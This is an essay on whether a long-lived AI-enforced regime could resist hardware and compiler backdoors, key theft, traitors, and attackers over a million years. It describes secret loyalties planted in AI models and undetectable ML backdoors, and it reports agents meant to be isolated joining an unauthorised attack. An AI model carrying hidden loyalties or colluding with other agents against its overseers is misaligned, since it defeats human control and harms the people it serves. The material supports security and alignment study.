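In 2016 Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan manufactured a processor with a backdoor that needed about as much circuitry as one logic gate. A capacitor in the backdoor gains a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs switch the wire too rarely to fill the capacitor. An attacker's program switches the wire rapidly until the capacitor is full, and the circuit then gives the program full privileges. A tester who didn't know how to trigger the backdoor would be very unlikely to trigger it by chance.

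Georg Becker and colleagues described an even less visible change in 2013. A factory could reduce the unpredictability of a random number generator from 128 bits to 32 by altering only the impurities that control how a few transistors behave. The wiring would look normal, and the output would pass standard statistical tests.

Inspection can catch a lot of tampering. In 2014 another team showed that an electron microscope can reveal impurity changes like Becker's. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany used one to photograph four chips, then compared the images with the original designs, to which other team members had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres, and leading AI chips are denser still.

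Microscope inspection of this kind destroys the chip, so a regime could examine only a sample. If a saboteur altered 1% of a batch, inspecting 300 chips would catch at least one altered chip about 95% of the time. But sampling would almost certainly miss one altered chip in a million, and a saboteur who knew where that chip was going could target a particular machine. To prevent this, the regime could assign chips to machines by lottery after they leave the factory.

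### Random numbers

Bad randomness undermines even the schemes that need no unproved assumptions. The generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which NIST standardised in 2006, used two fixed elliptic-curve points that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied. Anyone who knew the secret number linking the points could predict all later output after seeing about 30 bytes. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, but NIST withdrew the generator only in 2014, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. Meanwhile, an intruder at the network company Juniper had replaced one of the points in its firewalls, and so could take over the backdoor.

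An honest mistake did similar damage to Debian, a version of Linux. In 2006 a maintainer deleted some code that a testing tool had flagged, which removed nearly all the randomness used to make keys. For nearly two years, until someone noticed the mistake, each kind of machine could produce only 32,768 different keys of a given type and size.

The best defence is to combine several sources of randomness bit by bit, as a one-time pad combines a message with its key. The result is unpredictable if even one source is, as long as no compromised source can read the others' output before producing its own. The sources could include a chip from each factory and, for a few vital keys, dice.

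### Compilers and build tools

In 1984 Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler with a backdoor that appears nowhere in its source code. When the compiler translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a master password. It also recognises its own source code and adds the code for both steps to the new compiler. Thompson could then delete the backdoor code from the source, and anyone who used the old compiler to rebuild it from the clean source would get the backdoor again.

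David A. Wheeler worked out a good way to test a compiler for hidden backdoors. The tester first compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler. The resulting program should behave as the source says, though its machine code will differ from the suspect compiler's. The tester then uses this program to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler came from that source and always turns the same input into the same output, the second result should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden backdoor causes a mismatch unless the unrelated compiler has a matching backdoor.

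Many software projects now also use reproducible builds, in which anyone who translates the same source gets exactly the same file. Independent groups can then compare their files and detect a tampered build machine. Since 2023 the Guix project has built its software up from a 357-byte starting program, short enough for a person to check by hand.

These methods establish that a program matches its source, but the source itself can contain a backdoor. In 2024 someone put one in the published source package of xz, a compression tool. Under the name Jia Tan, they had spent over two years earning the trust of the volunteer who ran xz, and had become a maintainer. They hid the malicious code in test files, with a trigger in the build script. It would have given the holder of a secret key control of many Linux servers. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking half a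 second longer than usual and found the backdoor before most servers had installed it.

Proofs about finished binaries help against both attacks, because a login program with either backdoor would violate a specification that only authorised users can log in. The attacker would then have to corrupt the proof checker, which is small enough for several teams to write their own versions and compare the results.

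### A hundred thousand rebuilds

If a regime replaces its hardware every ten years, it rebuilds everything 100,000 times in a million years. Suppose each rebuild gives saboteurs a one in a thousand chance of making a fatal change that nobody finds. The chance of avoiding this every time is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the risk is one in 100,000 per rebuild, the chance is 37%. A 95% chance requires a risk below about one in two million per rebuild.

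No factory could demonstrate such a low risk. Instead, several independent factories could each make a version of the machine, and the versions would act only when a majority of them agreed. The table gives the highest risk of sabotage each factory could have if the regime still wanted a 95% chance.

| Independent factories | Factories a saboteur must corrupt | Tolerable risk for each factory, per rebuild |
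|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 2 million |
| 3 | 2 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 in 270 |
| 7 | 4 | 1 in 90 |

A 1% risk per factory seems achievable, but the calculation assumes that the factories fail independently. If they share a design file, a supplier or an undiscovered flaw, one attack can corrupt them all. The chance of such a shared failure must stay below one in two million per rebuild, however many factories there are. Factories run by copies of a single AI would be a poor check on one another. The devices that count the votes also need protection.

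The rebuilds aren't independent of one another either. Engineers design new chips on computers that use old ones, so a change in the old chips could copy itself into the new ones, as Thompson's backdoor does with compilers. To detect such changes, the regime could engrave the design of a simple processor on durable plates, store them in several places, and compare each new generation of chips with them. This works best if the design never changes, because every approved change needs a new reference, and a saboteur might slip something into it.

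The processor could be very simple. The MOS 6502, which ran many home computers around 1980, had only a few thousand transistors, each large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. It had no cache or branch prediction, so it would not be vulnerable to Spectre. By a rough estimate, it could check one of SLH-DSA's hash-based signatures in a few minutes. Hashing a terabyte of AI weights would take it about 30 years, but a dedicated hashing circuit with perhaps 100,000 transistors could do it in a few hours.

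### Effects nobody has modelled

Engineers can avoid many of these weaknesses by leaving out prediction, using static memory, verifying the start-up code and building the compiler from a program that people can read.

Physical effects are harder to deal with because a proof about a chip's logic assumes that the chip behaves like its diagram. Researchers described Rowhammer in 2014 and RowPress in 2023. Both disturb neighbouring rows of memory, RowPress by holding one row open for a long time. Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) reported *ColumnDisturb*, which acts along the memory's columns and can flip bits in as many as 3,072 rows at once. They found it in chips from all three major manufacturers, and it was worse in newer chips with smaller cells. Defences that refreshed only a row's nearest neighbours would not have prevented it.

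That makes three new effects in eleven years in one of the most closely studied components of a computer. Researchers may eventually find all such effects in a design that stays the same for thousands of years, especially one with large features and generous electrical margins. But nobody could prove that they had found them all, and making chips ever smaller would keep creating new ones.

The attacker also needs a way to trigger or measure an effect. A signature checker in a shielded vault, which runs no outside programs and accepts only short messages in a fixed format, offers few ways to do either. The AI that watches the population, however, has to take in whatever people write and say, and it runs on the densest chips available. In 2025 Chris Lin and colleagues at the University of Toronto used Rowhammer on a graphics processor to flip a single bit in an AI model's weights, which cut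 its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. Wrecking a model is much easier than making it serve someone else, and turning on error correction stopped this attack. But a fingerprint check on the stored weights would have missed the change, because it happened after the model had loaded.

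## Could insiders, successors and rival copies be kept out?

An official who holds the regime's signing key needs none of the attacks described so far. If that official signs an order to open the dam, the robot confirms that the signature is genuine, its verified software runs as specified, and the gates open. A valid signature shows which key signed an order, but not whether the person using the key still shares the founders' aims or whether someone is threatening that person's family.

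The usual remedy is to give no one that much authority alone. Cryptographers have good tools for dividing a secret or a decision among several parties, but they all break down if enough of the parties fail or collude at the same time.

### Splitting a key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's threshold scheme replaces the locks and keys with one number per scientist.

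In a small version of the scheme, any two of three officials can recover a secret. The arithmetic wraps round to 0 at 17. Suppose the secret is 11. Whoever sets it up picks a random number from 0 to 16, say 5, and adds it to the secret once for the first official, twice for the second and three times for the third.

| Official | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 + 5 | 16 |
| B | 11 + 10 = 21 | 4 |
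| C | 11 + 15 = 26 | 9 |

If A and B meet, they subtract A's share from B's and get 4 − 16 = −12, which wraps round to 5, the random number. They then subtract 5 from A's share to get 11. The other two pairs can also get 11 from their shares.

Without another share, A knows only the number 16. If the secret were 0, the random number would have to be 16, and if the secret were 1, it would have to be 15. Every possible secret fits exactly one random number, so A learns nothing about the secret, just as an attacker learns nothing from a one-time pad's ciphertext. The three shares lie on a straight line that starts at the secret, so any two of them determine the line and therefore the secret. For a threshold of three, the shares lie on a parabola instead, and higher thresholds use more complicated curves.

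With eleven shares and a threshold of six, the regime could still recover the secret if a fire destroyed five shares, and the secret would stay safe even if a thief copied five of the other six. Raising the threshold to nine would force conspirators to recruit nine holders, but any three holders could then block every order, including an urgent repair.

Shamir's example is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Three executives insert their cards into a device, which rebuilds the signing key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a cheque, unless they can tamper with the device and keep the key it rebuilds. Later schemes prevent this by having each holder compute part of the signature from their own share of the key, so the whole key never exists in one place.

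### A thief with plenty of time

A thief who has centuries can steal one share of a secret now and another in thirty years. In *Proactive Secret Sharing* (1995), Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues proposed replacing the shares regularly without changing the secret.

In the example above, the officials could choose a new random number, say 3. A adds 3 to the old share, B adds 6 and C adds 9, which gives new shares of 2, 10 and 1. These lie on a steeper line that still starts at 11, so any two of them recover the same secret. A thief who stole A's old share of 16 and B's new share of 10 would calculate the wrong secret, 5. In the full scheme, every holder contributes a random number, so nobody knows the total, and everyone erases their old share. As Herzberg and colleagues point out, refreshing the shares of a five-year secret every week cuts the time a thief has to steal enough of them from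 five years to one week.

Refreshing the shares regularly makes a secret much harder to steal over geological time. Suppose eleven holders each keep a share, any six shares reveal the secret, and each holder has a 1% chance of losing a share to the thief in any given week. Without refreshing, the thief would have six shares after about 17 months on average. With weekly refreshing, the thief needs six in the same week, and the chance of that happening in a million years is about 2%, if the thefts are independent.

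The scheme works only if the thief controls fewer than half of the holders in any one period. The messages that update the shares are encrypted, and someone who recorded them and later broke the encryption could bring old stolen shares up to date. A regime could avoid this by encrypting the updates with one-time pads. The 1995 version also needed all the holders to share a clock. *APSS*, by Zhou, Schneider and Van Renesse, removed that requirement, which makes it harder for an attacker to do damage by slowing down the network.

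### Reaching agreement with traitors

A regime might also divide its command among several centres so that none could launch a coup alone. But a disloyal centre could send conflicting messages to the others. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease worked out how many disloyal members such a group can tolerate.

Three centres can't withstand even one disloyal centre. Suppose the northern centre decides whether to open the dam and tells the southern and eastern centres, which then tell each other what they heard. In one case, the northern centre is loyal and tells both to keep the dam closed, but the eastern centre is disloyal and claims it was told to open it. The southern centre should keep the dam closed, because the loyal northern centre ordered it to.

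In another case the northern centre is the traitor. It tells the southern centre to hold and the eastern centre to open, and the eastern centre honestly reports what it heard. The southern centre has received the same messages as before, so it must again hold. By the same reasoning, the eastern centre must obey the order to open, so the two loyal centres act on opposite orders.

Adding a fourth centre solves the problem. The three centres that receive the order tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority. If the northern centre is loyal, at most one of the three is lying, so the loyal ones still follow the true order. If the northern centre is the traitor, the other three are honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same answer.

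In general, *n* parties can reach agreement despite *f* traitors only if *n* is at least 3*f* + 1. Lamport and colleagues proved that a looser goal, such as getting everyone to act at roughly the same time, needs just as many loyal parties. This limit matters for a regime that wants all its machines to change keys together.

The limit disappears if the centres can sign their messages. The eastern centre could then show the southern centre the order it received, and two contradictory orders signed by the northern centre would expose it as the traitor. An authentication code can't do this, because the eastern centre could have forged the tag itself. Eleven centres could survive three traitors with authentication codes alone, but five with signatures, because they could reliably count one another's votes and the loyal centres would still have a majority. The signatures that Chaum and Roijakkers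 devised in 1990 should make this possible without any unproved assumption, since they work for small, fixed groups such as these eleven centres.

### Do separate parties fail separately?

The 2% figure for stolen shares assumed that each holder's losses were independent of the others'. If there were a one in a billion chance each week that a single event exposed six shares at once, that would add about 5 percentage points to the risk over a million years.

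Engineers have tried to get independence by having separate teams write the same program and choosing among their outputs by vote, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* reported the best-known test of this method. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. They worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. The researchers then ran every version on a million random test cases.

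Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, and some students checked whether the angle at one of the points was 180 degrees but forgot that it could also be zero. Shared faults turned up across both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer had several in common with others. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

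They limited their conclusion to this one problem and didn't reject the method. Since no more than eight versions ever failed together, a vote among all 27 would have been right on every one of the million tests. But an attacker who had copies of the programs could search for the input that made the most of them fail, instead of choosing inputs at random.

Longer testing can't settle the matter. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that versions fail independently in systems that must almost never fail, because joint failures would be too rare to measure. The question has become more practical now that AI has made programs so easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one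 specification. If a single model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

Identical copies of an AI have the same weights, so a message that persuades one to ignore a conspiracy will probably persuade all the others that read it. A vote among a thousand copies protects against a faulty chip running one of them, but adds almost no protection against a flaw in the weights. Copies with different instructions or memories would respond somewhat differently, and models trained by separate teams on different data would differ more, though even those would probably have learned from much of the same human writing.

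Separate AI agents can also work together. According to the evaluation group METR, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another took part in an unauthorised attack on another company in July 2026.

### Telling a copy from the original

A saboteur could copy the enforcing AI, edit the copy's goals and start it on another machine. The copy would have every password in the original's memory, could answer any question about their shared past, and would know what the auditors usually check. The regime could give the original a new password, but only if it already knew which of the two was the original.

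The regime therefore has to store the proof of identity outside the AI's files, so that a copy of the files doesn't include it. A chip can sign messages with a secret key that it never releases. Herzberg and colleagues note that a thief who learns a server's private key can impersonate that server for as long as the key is in use. They first assume hardware of this kind, which lets an intruder use the key but not read it. They then drop that assumption and have the servers renew their keys regularly instead.

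A key in a chip identifies only the machine. If the saboteur loads the altered copy onto the original's computer, the chip will sign the copy's orders too. So the hardware must also check the weights' fingerprint before it signs anything. The attack on AMD's signed reports described earlier shows how such a check can fail.

An AI whose weights change as it works will stop matching its fingerprint within minutes, and the mismatch won't show whether the AI has learned a useful lesson or acquired a new goal. The regime could freeze the weights and have the AI keep what it learns as written notes. Auditors could read the notes, but a saboteur could add false ones, and a well-chosen false note might change the AI's behaviour as much as an edit to its weights would.

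### The successor's dilemma

A lawful successor inherits the chips as well as the passwords, so to bind that successor, the founders must decide what anyone will be able to change on the machines.

If the machines install any update signed with the right key, the constitution lasts only as long as every future holder of that key wants to keep it. If they accept no updates, nobody could ever fix a flaw like the one behind the KRACK attack on Wi-Fi.

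Splitting the update key among eleven holders helps until the holders need replacing. If each serves 22 years, one retires every two years on average. A leader who chooses all the replacements would control six shares after about twelve years without stealing anything. Refreshing the shares doesn't help, because the new holders receive theirs legitimately. The founders could let the holders choose their own successors, or draw them by lot, but someone still has to run the selection and hand over the shares.

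The founders could instead freeze a small core and let everything else change. The core might accept new software only if nine of the eleven holders sign it and a year has passed since they announced it. The delay would give other people time to object to a coup disguised as an update, but it would also give attackers a year to exploit any flaw that a legitimate update was meant to fix. An emergency exception would shorten the delay, but a usurper could invoke it too.

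Freezing the core's software wouldn't constrain a successor who could replace the hardware. A leader who can't alter the old robots might order a factory to build new ones with a different core. The old robots would have to recognise this as a breach of the constitution and stop it, so the founders would again depend on the enforcing AI's judgement. To recover from an intrusion, Herzberg and colleagues assume that someone can reboot the hacked server and reinstall its programs, and they acknowledge that everyone must trust that person to install the right ones.

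Finnveden and colleagues would avoid human succession by giving the job to an AI that never dies and that operators can restore from a stored original. If AI systems held the key shares too, no leader could fill vacancies with supporters. The regime would still have to replace their hardware. If they were all copies of one model, dividing the key among them would offer little protection against a flaw in that model.

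### Loyalties planted by the builders

An AI that never needs replacing would also keep any disloyalty it started with. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that developers of advanced AI could plant a secret loyalty in it and later use it to seize power. Because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, a model with a secret loyalty could pass it on to later models. Unlike the compiler and chip backdoors in the last section, a secret loyalty would be spread across billions of weights that nobody knows how to read fully.

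In some settings, finding a backdoor by searching a model's weights is infeasible. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved that a dishonest builder can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that nobody could feasibly detect by trying inputs and watching the results. For certain simple kinds of model, they proved that even a defender with the weights and all the training data couldn't feasibly detect one.

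These theorems rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, and the one about trying inputs requires only secure digital signatures. So if a regime could sign its orders securely, the people building its models could also hide this kind of backdoor. The stronger theorem doesn't cover large language models in general, so better tools for reading a model's internal computations might still find a loyalty planted in one. But a failed search wouldn't prove that there was none.

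Saboteurs who can only slip examples into the training data have a harder task. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the bad behaviour. The model has to learn the secret trigger from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the trigger too, so a trigger that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model.

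Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack worked and the defender could reconstruct it. When it depended on a much more complicated secret, both the attack and the reconstruction did no better than chance. An attacker who wants to hide a backdoor cryptographically needs more control over training, or direct access to the weights, which an AI's builders have and outsiders usually don't.

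The defender in that theorem already has examples of the trigger. Investigators might collect some from a series of small incidents. But a loyalty planted for a coup might be triggered only once, during the coup itself, so investigators would have no examples beforehand.

The lock-in argument relies on resets, tests and votes to keep an AI loyal. Resets work well against drift, persuasion and tampering that happen after the regime stores its master copy, and tests would catch a clumsy saboteur. But neither would stop a secret loyalty that the builders had planted before the copy was stored and hidden behind a trigger that testers can't produce. The regime also can't prove that the AI is loyal without a specification of loyalty.

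Voting could help protect the regime against disloyal builders if several teams trained separate models and the regime acted only when a majority of the models agreed. If each of five teams had an independent 1% chance of planting a loyalty to the same outside master, the chance that at least three would do so is about one in 100,000. If the regime trained new models every thirty years for a million years, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 28%.

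Training the models only once would keep the risk from builders very low, but any weakness in the models would then be permanent. The danger would also be greatest at the founding, when the regime has the least experience with its AI and the builders may be in a hurry. A hidden loyalty that survived the founding wouldn't necessarily make the regime less durable. The same resets and guarded copies would preserve that loyalty for a million years, and the regime would serve whoever had planted it.

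## Could defenders stay ahead of attackers indefinitely?

A regime doesn't need flawless defences if it can fix each weakness before an attacker exploits it. Whether it could keep this up for a million years depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack compared with defending. AI helps both sides, and experts disagree about which it will help more in the end.

### The case for defence

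Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that if everyone had a tool that finds every bug in any code, software developers would run it before releasing their code, and attackers who ran it afterwards would find nothing. He thinks the endgame is "very plausibly" bug-free code.

Steve Newman reaches a similar conclusion in *Cybersecurity and AI*, a guest essay for the Center for AI Safety. He argues that an ideal defender would design and run a system with no vulnerabilities, so even an ideal attacker couldn't break in. But he says only that progress "might" favour defence "in principle", and he expects many dramatic AI-enabled incidents unless people change how they maintain their systems.

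Bruce Schneier expects defenders to win in the long run. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, a May 2026 essay on Schneier on Security, he gives the example of Mozilla, which used Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them, so attackers can't use them against updated copies. He thinks the next few years will be more dangerous, because exploiting a flaw seems easier than fixing it and many systems never receive fixes.

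Defenders can also limit what attackers can target. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) points out that they can remove a risky feature, disconnect a machine or use software with a security proof, which even a superintelligent attacker couldn't break directly. They can also run the largest AI they can afford. An attacker inside their network has to use whatever computing power it can take without being noticed, or send data out and risk discovery.

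### The case for offence

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *The Coming Hackastrophe* (Overcoming Bias) that attackers currently have the advantage over defenders. Programmers have known for decades how to write fairly secure software, but most were in too much of a hurry to do so. The resulting flaws did limited harm when finding them took a lot of human work, but AI has made them much easier to find. Hanson expects the bad period to last perhaps a few years, until developers replace the weak software, so the attackers' current advantage is no reason to think that flaws will persist for ever.

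Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, makes a more lasting objection, which *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs from a podcast interview using language models. In this reconstruction, guaranteeing permanent control of a superintelligence would mean writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Yampolskiy contrasts this with ordinary cybersecurity, where people can recover from mistakes. A regime enforced by AI would have to control its own AI and keep hackers out, and it couldn't recover from an overthrow.

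Attackers also need to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a strong defensive AI that finds and fixes a million flaws, and a weaker offensive AI that finds a thousand. If both pick at random from 1,001,000 flaws, the defender misses 1,000, and the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one of those. If the defender missed only ten, the chance would be 1%. Lohn also considers a case where the stronger AI finds every flaw the weaker one can, so the weaker one has none left to exploit.

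Lohn collects nine arguments for each side and concludes that cyber conflict has too many aspects for a single answer. For example, attackers who want a ransom from anyone who will pay need only one badly defended hospital, but a rebel who wants to overthrow a regime has to beat that particular regime's defenses, which are probably the best in the world.

### More effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) found in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

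They compare this to building a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because invaders can go around it, so finishing the wall much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line didn't cover the Belgian border, and Germany attacked through the gap in 1940.

The same thing can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the attacker gets in by finding one that the defender missed.

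| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Attacker's chance of getting in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |
| 99.9% | 1% |

Better tools mostly help the attacker when both sides are poor at finding flaws, but they help the defender once both sides can find most of them, because few flaws are then left to exploit. A bigger program stays vulnerable until both sides have much better tools. If it had 1,000 flaws instead of ten, the attacker would still get in 63% of the time at the skill level in the last row.

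This result could reconcile Hanson's near-term pessimism with Buterin's long-term optimism. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that it assumes defenders spend the money. A dominant institution would have strong reason to spend it, and more money than anyone else. The calculation also assumes a fixed number of flaws, so it matters whether real software ever runs out of them.

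### Do flaws run out?

*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested whether the supply of flaws in existing code shrinks over time, using OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. It traced the flaws reported over seven and a half years and 15 versions. About 62% were already in the code at the start of that period. Reports of these old flaws became significantly rarer over the period, which suggests that the supply was shrinking.

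The number of old flaws shrank slowly, however, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years from the start of the study. If the number remaining halved every 2.6 years, a thousand flaws would take about 26 years to fall to one. That is far too slow for a company under attack, but it is a very small part of the time available to a regime with a million years ahead of it.

Evidence from other software is less encouraging. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla couldn't rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became more secure, but their newer code wasn't necessarily better than the old. Dana (2024), on a mailing list, quotes a study of open-source projects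 that found no evidence that programmers were introducing significantly fewer flaws.

Old code can therefore get safer while new code keeps adding flaws. In an essay published by the Hoover Institution, the security researcher Dan Geer concludes that stable code under stable oversight can gradually be cleared of flaws. A regime that stopped changing its software would benefit from this. But Geer also cites research showing that attackers find flaws faster in code they already know well, and after a thousand years they would know this code very well.

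A study of secret flaws gives another way to estimate the supply. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation examined more than 200 exploits for zero-days, flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before the flaws became public. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed only about 6% of the flaws in a stockpile. Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris used different data the same year and estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws are discovered independently by at least two people within a year.

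A small overlap between the flaws found in separate searches suggests that many more remain to be found. If two teams each find 100 flaws at random and only six are the same, the total is probably about 100 × 100 ÷ 6, or roughly 1,700. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake this way, by tagging some and counting how many of them appear in the next catch. Real searchers tend to find the easiest flaws first, which increases the overlap, so the true number could be much higher.

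### What Mythos and the autumn of 2026 showed

All these studies counted the flaws that people had found, so a fall in reports could just mean that searchers had run out of ideas. Strong evidence of this came in April 2026, when Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The flaw had been there for nearly the whole period that Ozment and Schechter studied. Similarly, Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox shortly after an earlier Anthropic model had found 22 others.

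The supply of findable flaws therefore depends on the searcher. A program can look almost free of flaws to human experts and still contain hundreds that a better searcher would find. The supply might seem to run out again with each generation of AI, until either no flaws remain or AI stops improving.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by withholding Mythos from the public and letting selected organisations use it to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The head start was short. According to Schneier, the UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already on sale, was about as capable, and a company called Aisle reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months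 ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

*Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, July 2026) reports that attackers typically took ten months to start exploiting a newly disclosed flaw five years earlier, but three hours by 2026. Organisations took 243 days on average to install a fix.

Attacks then rose sharply. In November, CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" since September. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* reported that Japan's privacy regulator had received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches probably involved AI.

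The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Most victims had left known weaknesses open. The rise in attacks is therefore good evidence that defenders are slow to fix known weaknesses, but only weak evidence about whether flaws eventually run out.

A dominant institution could order every machine to install a fix at once, so installation needn't take 243 days. But a faulty fix would then reach every machine at once. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a bad update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

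### Crypto-agility and layers

Crypto-agility is the cryptographic equivalent of installing a fix quickly. It is the ability to replace a scheme across a whole system soon after it weakens. An agile system keeps several schemes installed and labels every message with the one that protects it. When a scheme weakens, the operators send a signed instruction to stop accepting it.

This flexibility creates a new weakness if the machines still accept old schemes. In 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which made many browsers and websites fall back on 512-bit RSA keys, a key size left over from US export rules of the 1990s. Machines should therefore retire old schemes in a way that no later message can reverse.

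A regime can gain time to replace each scheme by layering several. If robots obey only orders with valid signatures under several unrelated schemes, a forger has to break all of them at the same time. The table shows the average time between occasions when every scheme in use is broken at once. It assumes that each scheme has a 4.5% chance of breaking each year, the rate estimated earlier from famous schemes, and that breaks are independent.

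| Schemes in use | Each broken scheme replaced after a month | After a year | After seven years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,000 years | 270 years | 60 years |
| 3 | 530,000 years | 4,200 years | 170 years |
| 4 | 110 million years | 73,000 years | 530 years |
| 5 | 23 billion years | 1.4 million years | 1,800 years |

Four schemes, each replaced within a month of being broken, would have about a 99% chance of getting through a million years without all being broken at once. But that month starts when an attacker finds the break, which may be long before the defenders hear of it. If breaks stayed secret for seven years, about as long as the average exploit in the RAND study, even five schemes would all be broken at once every 1,800 years on average.

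Defenders might also run out of new schemes. If four schemes each had a 4.5% chance of breaking each year, they would need about 180,000 replacements over a million years. Designers could probably produce endless variations on a hash function, though one discovery might break many of them. They have far fewer ideas to draw on for public-key encryption. No regime could keep replacing schemes at that rate, so breaks would have to become much rarer.

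### A million years of breaches

Suppose attackers seriously breach the whole system once a decade, or 100,000 times in a million years. For the system to have a 90% chance of surviving every breach, each one must have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being fatal. If that chance were one in a hundred, the system would have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The outlook is much better if the danger fades. Suppose the hazard rate, the regime's yearly chance of a fatal breach, starts at 1% and then declines exponentially with a time constant of 50 years, so that every 50 years it falls to 37% of its previous level. Added up over all future time, the hazard comes to

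1% × 50 = 0.5,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e⁻⁰·⁵, or about 61%. Nearly all the danger comes early, with 95% of the total in the first 150 years.

Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. They argue that whenever the regime notices a mistake, it can change its procedures to make similar mistakes less likely. But the result depends heavily on how the hazard continues to decline. In the table, every regime starts with a hazard of 1% a year.

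| How the hazard changes | Chance of surviving a million years |
|---|---|
| It never falls | About one in 10⁴³⁴³ |
| It halves in 50 years, falls to a third in 100 and a quarter in 150, and so on | 0.7% |
| It declines exponentially towards one in a million a year | 22% |
| It declines exponentially towards zero | 61% |

After a century, the hazard would be 0.33% a year in the second row and 0.14% in the last two. A regime would find it almost impossible to tell these rates apart, since it has only one history, which ends at the first overthrow. It could count smaller breaches, but those might become rarer only because attackers had learned to hide them.

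### Does discovery end?

The difference between those rows depends on whether attackers eventually stop discovering new methods. A fixed program has only finitely many flaws, and each one that remains can be found. Similarly, a particular scheme with a particular key length either has a feasible attack or doesn't. If a regime froze its designs and searched them thoroughly enough, there might eventually be no new attacks left to discover.

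Technological maturity would help defenders by ending the stream of new tools. But *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) points out that when a technology approaches its limits, a defender can no longer count on having better tools than the attacker, so the outcome depends on whether the technology itself favours attack or defence. For a small program with a complete proof, perfect tools favour defence, because there are no flaws left for an attacker to find.

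The enforcing AI may be easier to attack than to defend. Lohn notes that AI models have so far become easier to manipulate as they grew more capable, partly because they accept more kinds of input. An attacker with a copy of the AI could also try billions of messages on it before sending one to the original. The defender would have to find every message that could manipulate the AI, and nobody has a specification that would identify them all. The number of possible messages is finite, but so large that a defender could check only a tiny fraction of them in a million years.

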